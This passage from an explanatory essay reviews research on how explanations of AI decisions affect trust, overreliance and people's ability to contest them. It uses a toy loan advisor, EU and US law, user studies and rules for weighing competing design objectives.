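| Explanation | Intention to appeal (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| Process | 4.46 |
| Outcome | 4.33 |

The explanations seem to have worked mainly by making people feel respected. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the statistical relationship between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that explanations help people understand how AI works and signal that the court takes their concerns seriously. However, the press release reports no test of understanding. It also doesn't indicate that the researchers varied whether the ruling was correct, so the results cannot show whether the appeals people gave up were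 hopeless or good. Participants only imagined losing a case, so people with real money or their freedom at stake might be harder to reassure.

Whether fewer appeals are a good result depends on which ones disappear. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and half of the losing parties appeal when they get no explanation. Two different explanations each reduce the number of appeals by the same amount.

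| | Appeals against 900 right decisions | Appeals against 100 wrong decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Reassuring explanation | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Informative explanation | 320 | 80 | 400 |

The reassuring explanation makes everyone less likely to appeal. It prevents 90 pointless appeals, but it also leaves ten people with a wrong decision they would have overturned on appeal. The informative explanation helps people see whether they have a case, so it prevents 130 pointless appeals and leads to 30 more justified ones. Both explanations reduce the total number of appeals by 100, so a court that counted only the total would think them equally good.

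Appeals may matter for reasons other than correcting mistakes. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) examines how utilitarian, rights-based and relational theories of fair procedure differ in the value they give to a litigant's chance to contest. Someone who drops a hopeless appeal loses nothing if appeals matter only for their results. But if appeals are also a way of being heard by those in authority, feeling respected may be a poor substitute for a hearing. An explanation that makes people feel heard when nobody has listened to them resembles the sales explanations that create trust without evidence, although dissatisfied customers can usually go elsewhere.

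### What the law requires

If our lender operates in the European Union, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) sets out the relevant parts. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own point of view and contest the decision.

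Article 22 does not mention an explanation. The phrase "right to obtain an explanation" appears only in Recital 71, one of the introductory notes that help interpret the law, so lawyers have long disputed whether the right exists. State and colleagues argue that it must exist to some extent, because people can't contest a decision they don't understand.

Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The EU's Court of Justice considered what this means in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, recounted in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth ten euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her credit standing as too low. CK wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

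On 27 February 2025 the court ruled that the firm had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that CK could understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither the algorithm nor a description of every step of the computation would be enough. The court also suggested that it may be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

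Giving our applicant the formula 66 − 4 − 7 − 6 + 3 = 52 would not be enough without explaining what the numbers mean. The ruling's phrase "actually applied" also rules out the unfaithful free-text rationale. The ruling therefore gives little support to the view that people are owed only a justification written afterwards. Lenders also can't avoid the duty simply by citing trade secrets. State and colleagues note that the GDPR gives trade secrets some protection, but official guidance says that companies may not use that protection to refuse to give any information.

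Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk AI system have an explicit right to ask the organisation that used it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could help when a person makes the final decision with an AI's advice, which Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover. The Act lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use. But the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for a second group, 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit assessment. Article 86 is not one of those duties, but it depends on a system counting as high-risk, so credit applicants probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

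US law is older and more specific. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal, and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, bars lenders from saying only that the applicant's score was too low. Lenders need not explain how each factor counted against the applicant, so a notice listing "existing debts, missed payments, income" could be enough. Such a notice could reveal a false record, but it would not tell our applicant how much debt to pay off. Congress put the duty to give reasons in the statute, so regulators cannot remove it by withdrawing their guidance on AI.

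### What legal experts found lacking

Whether standard explanation methods satisfy the GDPR is a separate question, which State and colleagues put to specialists in the law on AI. They contacted about thirty and received nine usable questionnaires, then held six interviews. The experts played the part of a bank's legal consultant who reviews explanations for customers refused a loan. Each expert saw three of these four types:

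- a SHAP chart of what mattered to the model overall
- a SHAP chart for the individual customer
- similar customers whom the model would have accepted, generated by a method called DiCE
- a rule that led to refusal and another that would have led to approval, generated by a method called LORE

Most of the experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought they gave too little information. The chart of the whole model did worst, because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. One expert wrote of this chart that "as a user, I would need additional training". The experts disagreed about the chart for the individual customer, although one thought it would at least show customers where to enquire further. Some experts found the rules fairly clear, while others thought them too difficult for an ordinary customer.

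The examples of accepted customers were the most useful for understanding the decision, and a small majority thought them suitable for contesting it. But the experts thought them inadequate for checking whether the refusal was lawful and fair. One said the explanation "seems great to make a customer happy" because it tells them how to improve their chances, but could not see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. Counterfactuals may therefore satisfy customers and help them plan but do little to expose unfair treatment, a worry Pamuk shares.

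In the interviews, two experts argued strongly that the bank should add a justification, so that customers learn both its grounds for refusal and why those grounds are acceptable. One pointed out that these explanations mostly leave out the arguments people would want to make against a decision. A customer might want to say that the missed payments happened during an illness, but they can't tell from a SHAP chart whether that would matter.

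State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. They concluded that compliance depends largely on whether an explanation lets people exercise their rights. The study had too few experts to rank the methods, and only four of them saw the LORE rules. The experts were also judging what an average customer would understand, but no customers took part.

Each expert reviewed one correct refusal and one mistaken one, and asked for much the same information in both cases. This makes sense, because a lender rarely knows at the time which of its refusals are mistakes. If it gave full explanations only when it suspected an error, the people with the best grounds for a challenge would often not receive them.

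## Designs that help non-experts check advice

An AI advisor, like a lender, can rarely identify its own mistakes, so the person who gets the advice has to do some of the checking. Designers have tried to make that checking easier or more likely. Five of their designs would look like this on the toy loan advisor's website.

| Design | What the applicant sees | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|---|
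| Reasons for and against | "Expect refusal, because your debts and missed payments cost you 13 points. On the other hand, you have a steady job, and £4,000 less debt would be enough." | Weigh two arguments |
| Limits stated beforehand | "This advisor is often wrong about self-employed people." | Decide whether the warning applies to them |
| Answering first | "Do you think the lender will approve you?" | Commit to an answer before seeing the advice |
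| Conversation | A box for questions such as "What if I paid off £2,000?" | Think of useful questions |
| Social explanation | "An independent auditor has tested this advisor." | Decide whether to believe the auditor |

### Reasons for and against

An explanation that gives only reasons for an answer can make a wrong answer convincing. If it also gives reasons against the answer, readers don't need the expertise to think of those objections themselves.

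Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on people who mostly could not check the answers. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. An AI had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

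Five groups of 25 people took part. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the text the model produced while working on the problem. The third saw a summary of that trace, similar to what many chatbots display. The fourth read a one-sided explanation that a language model wrote afterwards to defend the answer. The fifth read arguments for and against the answer.

In the results, *false trust* is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Accepting answers at random would give a rate of about 50%.

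| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| For and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

People who read both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this design improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. That conclusion is too strong, because people who saw the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so a gap of six or seven points in correct judgements could easily be due to chance.

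Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Each cell of the next table gives the share of correct judgements, then false trust.

| What people saw | "I know it" | "I might solve it" | "I cannot solve it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% / 29.2% | 47.4% / 51.0% | 46.7% / 54.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% / 33.3% | 61.0% / 37.3% | 51.2% / 53.6% |
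| Summary of reasoning | 79.2% / 21.4% | 51.8% / 44.9% | 57.0% / 48.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% / 33.3% | 61.7% / 41.3% | 58.9% / 43.9% |
| For and against | 61.5% / 28.6% | 64.0% / 35.7% | 56.7% / 45.9% |

Arguments on both sides worked best for people who thought they might solve the problem. People who could not solve it are the closest to non-experts. They did slightly better with the reasoning trace, although the paper recommends arguments on both sides for them too. Among people who said they knew the solution, those who read both sides made the fewest correct judgements. Perhaps the argument against a correct answer led some of them to reject it, but the problems were so hard that this group probably made few judgements.

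Participants found the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for both sides and 56.5% for the trace. But a different model had written that explanation after the answer was fixed. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged correctly 55.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% judged correctly when they found it unhelpful.

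The main drawback of giving both sides is that people also read a case against good advice, which matters more when the AI is usually right. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. Out of 100 answers, people who read both sides would accept about 1.4 fewer wrong ones than people who read the trace, but would reject about 5.8 more right ones. Reading both sides would be better only if accepting a wrong answer were at least four times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

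### Telling people the limits beforehand

A company can also warn people about an AI's weaknesses before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested such a warning with 418 people in the UK, after publicly registering their hypotheses. Each participant saw 15 photographs of skin lesions, each with an AI's melanoma score, a heat map and a reliability score, which was lower for photographs unlike those the AI was trained on.

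Everyone learned how accurate the system was overall. The researchers then varied the rest of the introduction:

- no examples
- two examples of confident predictions
- two examples of unconfident predictions
- one example of each
- one example of each, with a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same

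For every photograph, participants rated how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy. The researchers measured calibration, meaning how close these ratings came to the AI's actual performance, which they calculated in six ways.

The warning had a small, inconsistent effect. On three of the six measures for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy, people who saw the AI's limits differed significantly in calibration from people who saw no examples. A general questionnaire about trust showed no such difference after the researchers adjusted for how trusting people were to begin with. The introduction people saw explained about 3% of the variation in how well they calibrated their ratings of the predictions, while the set of photographs they saw explained more than 30%.

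Surprisingly, people who were warned about the limits trusted the predictions more than people who saw no examples (about 73 against 67 out of 100). They may have taken the company's candour as a good sign. But they had also seen two examples, and their trust did not differ significantly from that of people who saw the same examples without the warning, so the experiment can't show that the warning itself raised trust.

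Ventura and colleagues expected calibration to improve with practice but found no evidence that it did. This is not very surprising, because participants did not know the true diagnoses and so could not learn from the AI's mistakes. The researchers also could not fit a reliable statistical model of calibration over time, so they may have missed a modest improvement.

Chiang and Yin found that a tutorial on an AI's limits reduced overreliance, as reported in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025). Such a tutorial probably helps more when people can easily tell whether a limit applies to them. Someone who reads that a loan advisor is often wrong about self-employed people knows whether they are self-employed, but someone who learns that blurring can change a skin diagnosis still has to judge whether their own photograph is too blurred. A confidence score for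 each case could spare them that judgment, but Cohen and colleagues found that a model can give a wrong answer with very high confidence.

Such a warning takes very little time to read. The burden is mainly on the company, which has to find out where its advisor fails and then admit it to customers.

### Whether people read explanations at all

Warnings and counterarguments don't help people who skip them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered this problem by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, while studying how the design of explanations affects trust. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw the suggestion of an AI that was right 73% of the time, and then made a final choice. The analysis covers 283 people, who saw either no explanation or one in the form of highlighted data, a bar chart or a text. All three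 forms gave the same information.

To check that people were paying attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations. It told participants to choose the option that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the hidden instruction.

That figure exaggerates how little people read. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and Spillner and colleagues admit they hid it too well. Participants also seem to have taken the task seriously, since their accuracy rose from 65.5% alone to 72.3% with the AI. But they spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. They also took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. People seem to read selectively, and most closely when the advice surprises them.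 If so, an explanation is least likely to help them catch a mistake they share with the AI.

People can spend longer on an explanation and still fail to spot bad advice. Participants spent four times as long on their final choice with the text as with no explanation, and the text was also the most persuasive format. Among readers of the text with no experience of AI, 76.7% gave up a wrong answer when the AI was right, but 73.3% gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong. Those with some experience were harder to persuade, at 51.1% and 36.9% respectively. The researchers present these subgroup figures only as description, but the text apparently did almost nothing to help people new to AI tell good advice from bad.

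### Making people answer first or pause

*Cognitive forcing* is a more direct way to make people think about advice before they accept it, for example by making them wait or give their own answer first. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to stop people from acting on a first impression.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with three forcing designs, which are meant to make people think about the AI's advice. In one of them, people made a decision before they saw the AI's recommendation. The forcing designs reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations did. But people liked and trusted the effective designs less, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking (a trait called need for cognition).

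Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog*, a 2026 paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. In the loan study by He and colleagues, people still relied far too heavily on the AI when they had to answer first. Xu and colleagues found that the order of advice made no significant difference to final accuracy in skin diagnosis.

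Forcing can also make people too stubborn. In Spillner and colleagues' study, the longer participants spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to change it when the AI disagreed. Across the whole study, participants kept a wrong answer about half the time when the AI was right. People who have thought hard about a question may become attached to their answer, which is a drawback if they know little about the subject.

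When a design makes people pause to check AI advice, what they think about may matter more than the pause itself. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. An AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions. Others considered what would happen if one of the plan's main steps changed, some did both exercises, and a control group did neither.

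The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Doing both exercises seemed to bring no extra benefit and may have done harm. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so they again preferred a design that was not the most effective.

These tasks are more like office work than personal advice, but questions about assumptions might work well for a loan applicant. The advisor could ask, "We have assumed that your income will stay at £24,000. Is that right?" An applicant who is about to start a better job can answer this without knowing anything about credit scoring. They may find it much harder to predict the lender's decision, and a poor guess would not help them judge the advice.

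### Detail on request and in conversation

People who want different things from an explanation could ask for what they need. A website can put each type of explanation behind a tab, or let people ask a chatbot questions. This lets them skip detail they don't want, but they have to know what to ask.

He and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, compared these options in an experiment with 306 people, about three-quarters of whom had no background in machine learning. Participants acted as lenders and used eleven facts about each of ten loan applicants to decide whether they were creditworthy. They made a decision, saw the prediction of an AI that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their minds.

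One group received no explanations. A second had a dashboard with five types of explanation, including feature importance, counterfactuals and a tool for changing an applicant's details. A third chose from set questions to get the same explanations from a simple chatbot. A fourth used a version of this chatbot that steered them back to the three facts they had considered most important, to encourage them to examine their own reasoning. The last group could type any question to a chatbot that used GPT-4, a large language model.

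| Support | Switched to right advice | Kept a right answer when the advice was wrong | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Simple chatbot | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Steering chatbot | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| Language model chatbot | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

All four kinds of explanation increased overreliance. Without explanations, people kept a correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong 57% of the time on average. With the language model chatbot, they did so only 11% of the time, which was also significantly worse than with the dashboard. The simple chatbot helped people accept correct advice, but final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group was less accurate than the AI would have been alone.

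The language model group also took almost three times as long as the group without explanations. Its members did worst on a test of understanding, which compared the three facts they had relied on most with the facts that mattered most to the AI. The test is imperfect, because people might understand what the AI used and still prefer to rely on something else. The group's ratings of how useful, clear and complete the explanations were did not differ significantly from those of the other groups, so the ratings gave no sign of a problem.

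He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, which a fluent conversation might strengthen. Someone who gets sensible replies to several questions may feel they have examined the advice thoroughly. But the replies only explained the AI's prediction and gave no independent evidence about the applicant. Interaction may also make people more forgiving. In the *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, which had only 15 participants, people were more willing to accept the less accurate AI if they could interpret or challenge its reasoning.

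A chatbot might better help people check its advice if it volunteered reasons to doubt it. An applicant who asks only "Why would they refuse me?" will hear about debts and missed payments, and may never think to ask how often the chatbot is wrong about people like them.

### Explaining who built and checked the system

Most passengers don't know how a plane flies, but they board because they trust the institutions that certify aircraft and license pilots. *Social explanations* apply this idea to AI by describing the people, rules and organisations around the system, so the reader doesn't have to understand its calculations.

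In *Social Explainability of AI*, Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues first asked 24 members of the public what they would like to know about AI systems. People wanted to know about data collection, confidentiality, mistakes, and who regulates AI. The researchers used these answers to write explanations for online advertisements and showed them to 350 people in the UK.

A technical explanation listed the factors behind an advertisement, with percentages such as 20% for search history. A social explanation might include a statement that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had certified the AI, or that the company would not pass on the user's data. Combined explanations also included the fact that the person had searched for a related product. Participants rated their confidence in the system and how much they liked using it for decisions, and the average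 of these ratings was the measure of trust.

Among people who rated their digital skills as excellent, technical explanations produced the most trust, but among those who rated their skills as only "satisfactory", they produced the least. Trust varied much less between these groups with social and combined explanations, and combined explanations produced more trust overall than purely social ones. The differences were small, and average trust was only 2.32 out of 5. All the participants could use an online survey platform, so the sample excluded the least digitally literate people.

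The study measured only trust, so it cannot show whether social explanations help anyone notice bad advice. The advertisements also weren't tailored to the participants.

Social explanations also differ in how much evidence they provide. Even a company that sells its customers' data can write "We value your right to privacy". A certificate is better evidence if a bad system would fail the audit and people can confirm the certificate with its issuer. For a loan advisor, the certificate would also have to cover the quality of the advice, since a regulator might approve how a system handles data without checking whether its predictions are right. People can read a certificate in seconds, but somebody has to pay for the audit.

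### Verification instead of explanation

Some researchers think outside checks should replace explanations altogether. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) criticise after-the-fact explanations of complex models. They do not object to models simple enough to read, so their criticism does not apply to the toy loan advisor.

They argue that if an explanation matched the model completely, the model would already be understandable and would not need a separate explanation. If it doesn't match completely, nobody knows where it goes wrong without a further explanation, which has the same problem. They also argue that explanations of complex models are either faithful but too difficult for most people, or easy but misleading.

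The dilemma assumes that an explanation must describe the whole model. A counterfactual explanation describes only how changing an input would change the output, and anyone with access to the model can confirm it by entering the changed figure. The dilemma is more convincing as an argument against free-text rationales and estimated feature lists, which are much harder to confirm.

Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts in the subject should test an AI's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the systems that do well. Doctors have safely used acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades without fully understanding its mechanism, because clinical trials showed that it works. Patients take prescribed drugs because they trust their doctor and pharmacist. Similarly, non-experts would benefit from AI through a "reliance-trust chain", in which they rely on outputs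 that trusted experts have verified.

This proposal is appealing because it accepts that lay users often can't verify advice themselves, but that also makes it difficult. If experts test the system as a whole, the applicant learns only how often it is right. An advisor that is right for 80 people out of 100 might deserve its certificate, but the applicant still has to decide whether they are one of the other 20. If experts verify each piece of advice instead, a loan officer must look at every case, and the AI saves much less work. Many people presumably turn to an AI advisor because they have no expert to ask.

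Experts can also miss errors. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, whose accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased AI with explanations. The explanations did not help them recognise the bias. Afroogh and colleagues treat this as evidence against explanations, but it also gives reason to doubt that an expert's approval of a single prediction makes that prediction safe.

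Explanations can still help people somewhat when they cannot verify an answer. Among participants in Palod and colleagues' study who could not solve the problem, correct judgements rose from 46.7% with the answer alone to between 51.2% and 58.9% with an explanation, depending on its type. This gain is modest, since guessing would give 50%. Even the participants with the best results accepted many wrong answers, so there is little reason to leave the checking to users.

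*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. A loan applicant can check the facts in an explanation, but not whether 2 points per £1,000 of debt is the right penalty. An auditor with many borrowers' repayment records could check the penalty once for everybody, but would not spot a false entry in this applicant's file. The applicant could spot it in seconds if the website showed which facts it had used and asked whether they were right.

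## Choosing an explanation when the objectives conflict

A website that lists the facts it used makes a false entry easier to spot, but applicants may learn more from a counterfactual and prefer to read a fluent paragraph. A lender that can show only one explanation has to decide how much each advantage matters.

### Four explanations and three rules

Suppose the lender tests four explanations from the toy loan advisor on a few hundred applicants:

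- Number only: "Chance of refusal: 84%."
- Short list: "Existing debts −7, missed payments −6, income −4, time in job +3."
- Long rationale: 400 words of fluent prose about the applicant's finances, written by a language model.
- Counterfactual with limits: "With £4,000 less debt, you could expect approval. This advisor is often wrong about self-employed people."

The scores in the next table are invented. Tested understanding is the percentage of test questions that applicants answer correctly, and rejection of wrong advice is the percentage of wrong recommendations they reject. Ability to contest is the percentage of applicants who notice a false entry that the lender planted in their test file. Satisfaction is an average rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

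| | Tested understanding | Rejection of wrong advice | Ability to contest | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 30 | 45 | 10 | 40 |
| Short list | 55 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Long rationale | 45 | 25 | 45 | 90 |
| Counterfactual with limits | 70 | 65 | 40 | 65 |

One way to choose is a *weighted sum*. The lender gives each score a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, then multiplies and adds. With equal weights, the counterfactual gets:

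0.25 × 70 + 0.25 × 65 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.25 × 65 = 60

The counterfactual scores highest, ahead of the short list (56), the long rationale (51) and the number (31). If satisfaction instead gets half the weight and the other three scores share the rest equally, the rationale scores highest with 64, against 62 for the counterfactual.

The lender could instead set *minimum standards* and choose the most satisfying explanation that meets them. If applicants must score at least 50 on each of understanding, rejecting wrong advice and being able to contest, only the short list passes.

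The most cautious rule is to discard an explanation only if another does better on every score. The short list does better than the number on all four scores, so the lender discards the number. Each of the remaining three explanations is best on at least one score, so the lender still has to choose among them.

| Rule | Choice | What applicants lose |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Counterfactual with limits | 30 fewer in 100 notice a false entry than with the list |
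| Weighted sum, half for satisfaction | Long rationale | They reject 40 fewer of every 100 wrong recommendations than with the counterfactual, and score 25 points lower on the test |
| Minimum standards | Short list | Understanding, rejection of wrong advice and satisfaction are each 15 points lower than with the counterfactual |
| Discard what another beats on every count | None yet: three remain | Nothing, since the number was worse than the list in every way |

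A weighted sum lets a high score on one objective make up for a low score on another. When satisfaction has half the weight, one extra point of satisfaction offsets three points lost on the other objectives. The lender could therefore choose an explanation that leads applicants to follow more wrong advice because it pleases them more. A weighted sum also ranks one option first even if every option is bad.

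Minimum standards avoid both problems, but the result depends heavily on where the lender sets them. If it lowered the minimum for ability to contest to 40, the counterfactual would pass and the lender would choose it for its higher satisfaction score. The list only just passes on rejection of wrong advice, and in a test with 100 people, chance could move a score of 50 by about ten points either way. If the lender raised the minimum for rejection of wrong advice to 60, no explanation would meet all the standards. The lender would then have to design a better one, perhaps by adding the list to the counterfactual, and test whether people can use the longer version.

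A lender can discard only the explanations that another option beats on every criterion. This rule needs no weights or minimums, so people with different values can agree on it. But it becomes less useful with each criterion the lender adds, because it rules out fewer options. If reading time counted too, the number would no longer be discarded, because it takes two seconds to read.

For loan advice, minimum standards seem the best of the three. Enjoying an explanation does little to make up for following wrong advice, and the law already sets some of the minimum standards for explaining a refusal.

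### Priorities for different tasks

To set its weights or minimums, the lender could start by asking people what matters to them. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 online workers to rate the importance of twelve qualities of an explanation. The workers, who had some experience of investing, imagined using an AI investment advisor, while each expert considered one of five applications, including loans. Of the workers, 27 said they knew nothing about explainable AI or were only somewhat knowledgeable.

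The experts' priorities varied with the task, but the type of application made no significant difference. These are some of the average ratings from both groups, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Quality of the explanation | Finding out what the AI can do | Making a decision with its advice | Auditing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to how the AI works | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Shows how certain the AI is | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
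| Open about its own limits | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.36 |
| Easy to understand | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Complete | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |

The importance of completeness varied most across tasks. People wanted a complete explanation when they had to check a whole system, but cared much less about completeness when deciding what to do with one piece of advice. Faithfulness had the highest average importance across all tasks, though participants seemed willing to give up a little of it when getting to know a system. One expert thought leaving out some details could help newcomers.

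Liao and colleagues suggest using such ratings to set the weights in a weighted sum, with different weights for each task. But the ratings are a poor guide to how large those weights should be. For decisions, the twelve ratings ranged from 3.09 to 4.31, so weights in proportion to them would be nearly equal. People can also rate two qualities as very important without considering how much of one they would give up for the other. Liao and colleagues advise caution about the numbers because the samples were small and opinions may not match behaviour.

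The two groups disagreed about some qualities. For decision-making, the experts rated the ability to answer follow-up questions highest (4.29), while the workers gave it 3.81. The workers cared more than the experts about explanations tailored to their needs (3.88 against 3.14 across all tasks). The experiment by He and colleagues gives reason to doubt the experts' preference for follow-up questions, because people with a language model chatbot followed more wrong advice than people with a fixed dashboard.

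*“Good” XAI Design*, an early-stage study of 87 members of the public and everyday situations, found instead that people valued comprehensibility most. Contrastivity (saying why the AI gave one answer rather than another) seemed to have negative effects overall, although researchers often recommend it and Winikoff's participants trusted contrastive explanations more than full ones. These results are hard to reconcile without knowing what people were trying to do, which supports the recommendation in *“Good” XAI Design* to start from the goal and work back to the design.

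Even if everyone put comprehensibility first, a lender would still need to test whether people understand its explanations. Xuan and colleagues found that people can miss the limits of charts they find easy to understand.

### What makes people satisfied

Satisfaction is the easiest of the four scores to collect, so a lender might hope that it reflects the others. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) examined how satisfaction relates to ratings of an explanation's other qualities. They had 206 people rate 30 counterfactual explanations and used the answers of 196. In one explanation, a divorced 31-year-old woman with a high-school education learned that she would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary.

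Participants rated their overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. Most of the scales ran from 1 to 6, while complexity ran from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex). The best-fitting weighted sum was roughly:

satisfaction = 0.18 + 0.36 × feasibility + 0.36 × trust + 0.17 × completeness + 0.08 × complexity + 0.07 × consistency + 0.02 × fairness − 0.07 × understandability

Feasibility is how realistic the suggested change seems, and trust here is the belief that the change would bring about the promised result. The formula accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in satisfaction. The other five ratings alone still account for 58%, because people who liked an explanation tended to rate it highly on almost everything.

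The small number for understandability does not necessarily mean that people disliked explanations they understood. The question asked only about the wording, mainly to detect participants with poor English, and most people gave high ratings. For complexity, the ideal rating was in the middle of the scale, which a straight-line formula can't represent. This weakens Domnich and colleagues' interpretation of the complexity result as a sign that extra detail need not reduce satisfaction.

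The result for fairness matters more to a lender. If the other ratings stayed the same, a two-point increase in feasibility would raise predicted satisfaction by 0.72, while the same increase in fairness would raise it by only 0.03. People did care about fairness to some extent, since every explanation with a low fairness rating also had a low satisfaction rating. But a designer who used this formula to increase satisfaction would have almost no reason to work on fairness, and would instead look for changes that seem achievable, such as £4,000 less debt rather than £8,000 more income.

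That may well be helpful, but the ratings can't show whether the change would work. The study measured trust only as a belief, and an applicant can believe a promise that will no longer hold under the lender's next model. Nobody took a test or had to find an error, so the study gives no reason to substitute satisfaction for the other three scores.

### Putting requirements in order

Another approach is to rank the requirements. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that proposed ways to score explanations by computer, without asking people. They sorted the methods into 41 groups and derived seven requirements, which they put in this general order:

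1. Fidelity, their term for faithfulness, which for them includes completeness.
2. Consistency (the same case always gets the same explanation) and continuity (similar cases get similar explanations).
3. Parsimony (the explanation is short) and plausibility (it fits what people expect).
4. Coverage (every case gets an explanation) and efficiency (the method is fast and works with many models).

Fidelity comes first because an explanation that does not have to be correct could contain any claim. A lender that blamed debt for every refusal would give short, consistent explanations, but they would mislead anyone refused for missed payments. Dembinsky and colleagues accept that the order of the requirements can change with the context, and that some may not matter for a particular use.

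Their order resembles a set of minimum standards, but they don't specify the minimums. They found few scoring methods with a clear threshold for a good explanation, and no agreement on how to combine the scores. The methods also suit some types of explanation much better than others. The review found published uses with feature importance for most of the 25 groups of methods that apply to it, but published uses with free-text rationales for only two groups. A lender that put faithfulness first would therefore have the fewest tools for checking free-text rationales, the explanations that most need checking.

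### Stating the objectives first

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called MIND-X that makes designers state their objectives. Designers first define the AI model and find out how users think about the task. A language model then generates explanations in the users' terms. Next, the designers write down what the explanations should achieve, adapt the explanations to those goals and test them on people.

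The researchers used the method to explain why an AI judged product reviews fake or genuine. They chose six objectives from earlier research: understandability, satisfaction, trust, low mental effort, support for decisions and persuasiveness. They asked 166 online shoppers to compare a language model's explanations with highlighted words from an older system. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to 2 (language model much better), the language model's explanations averaged 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 1.04 for persuasiveness.

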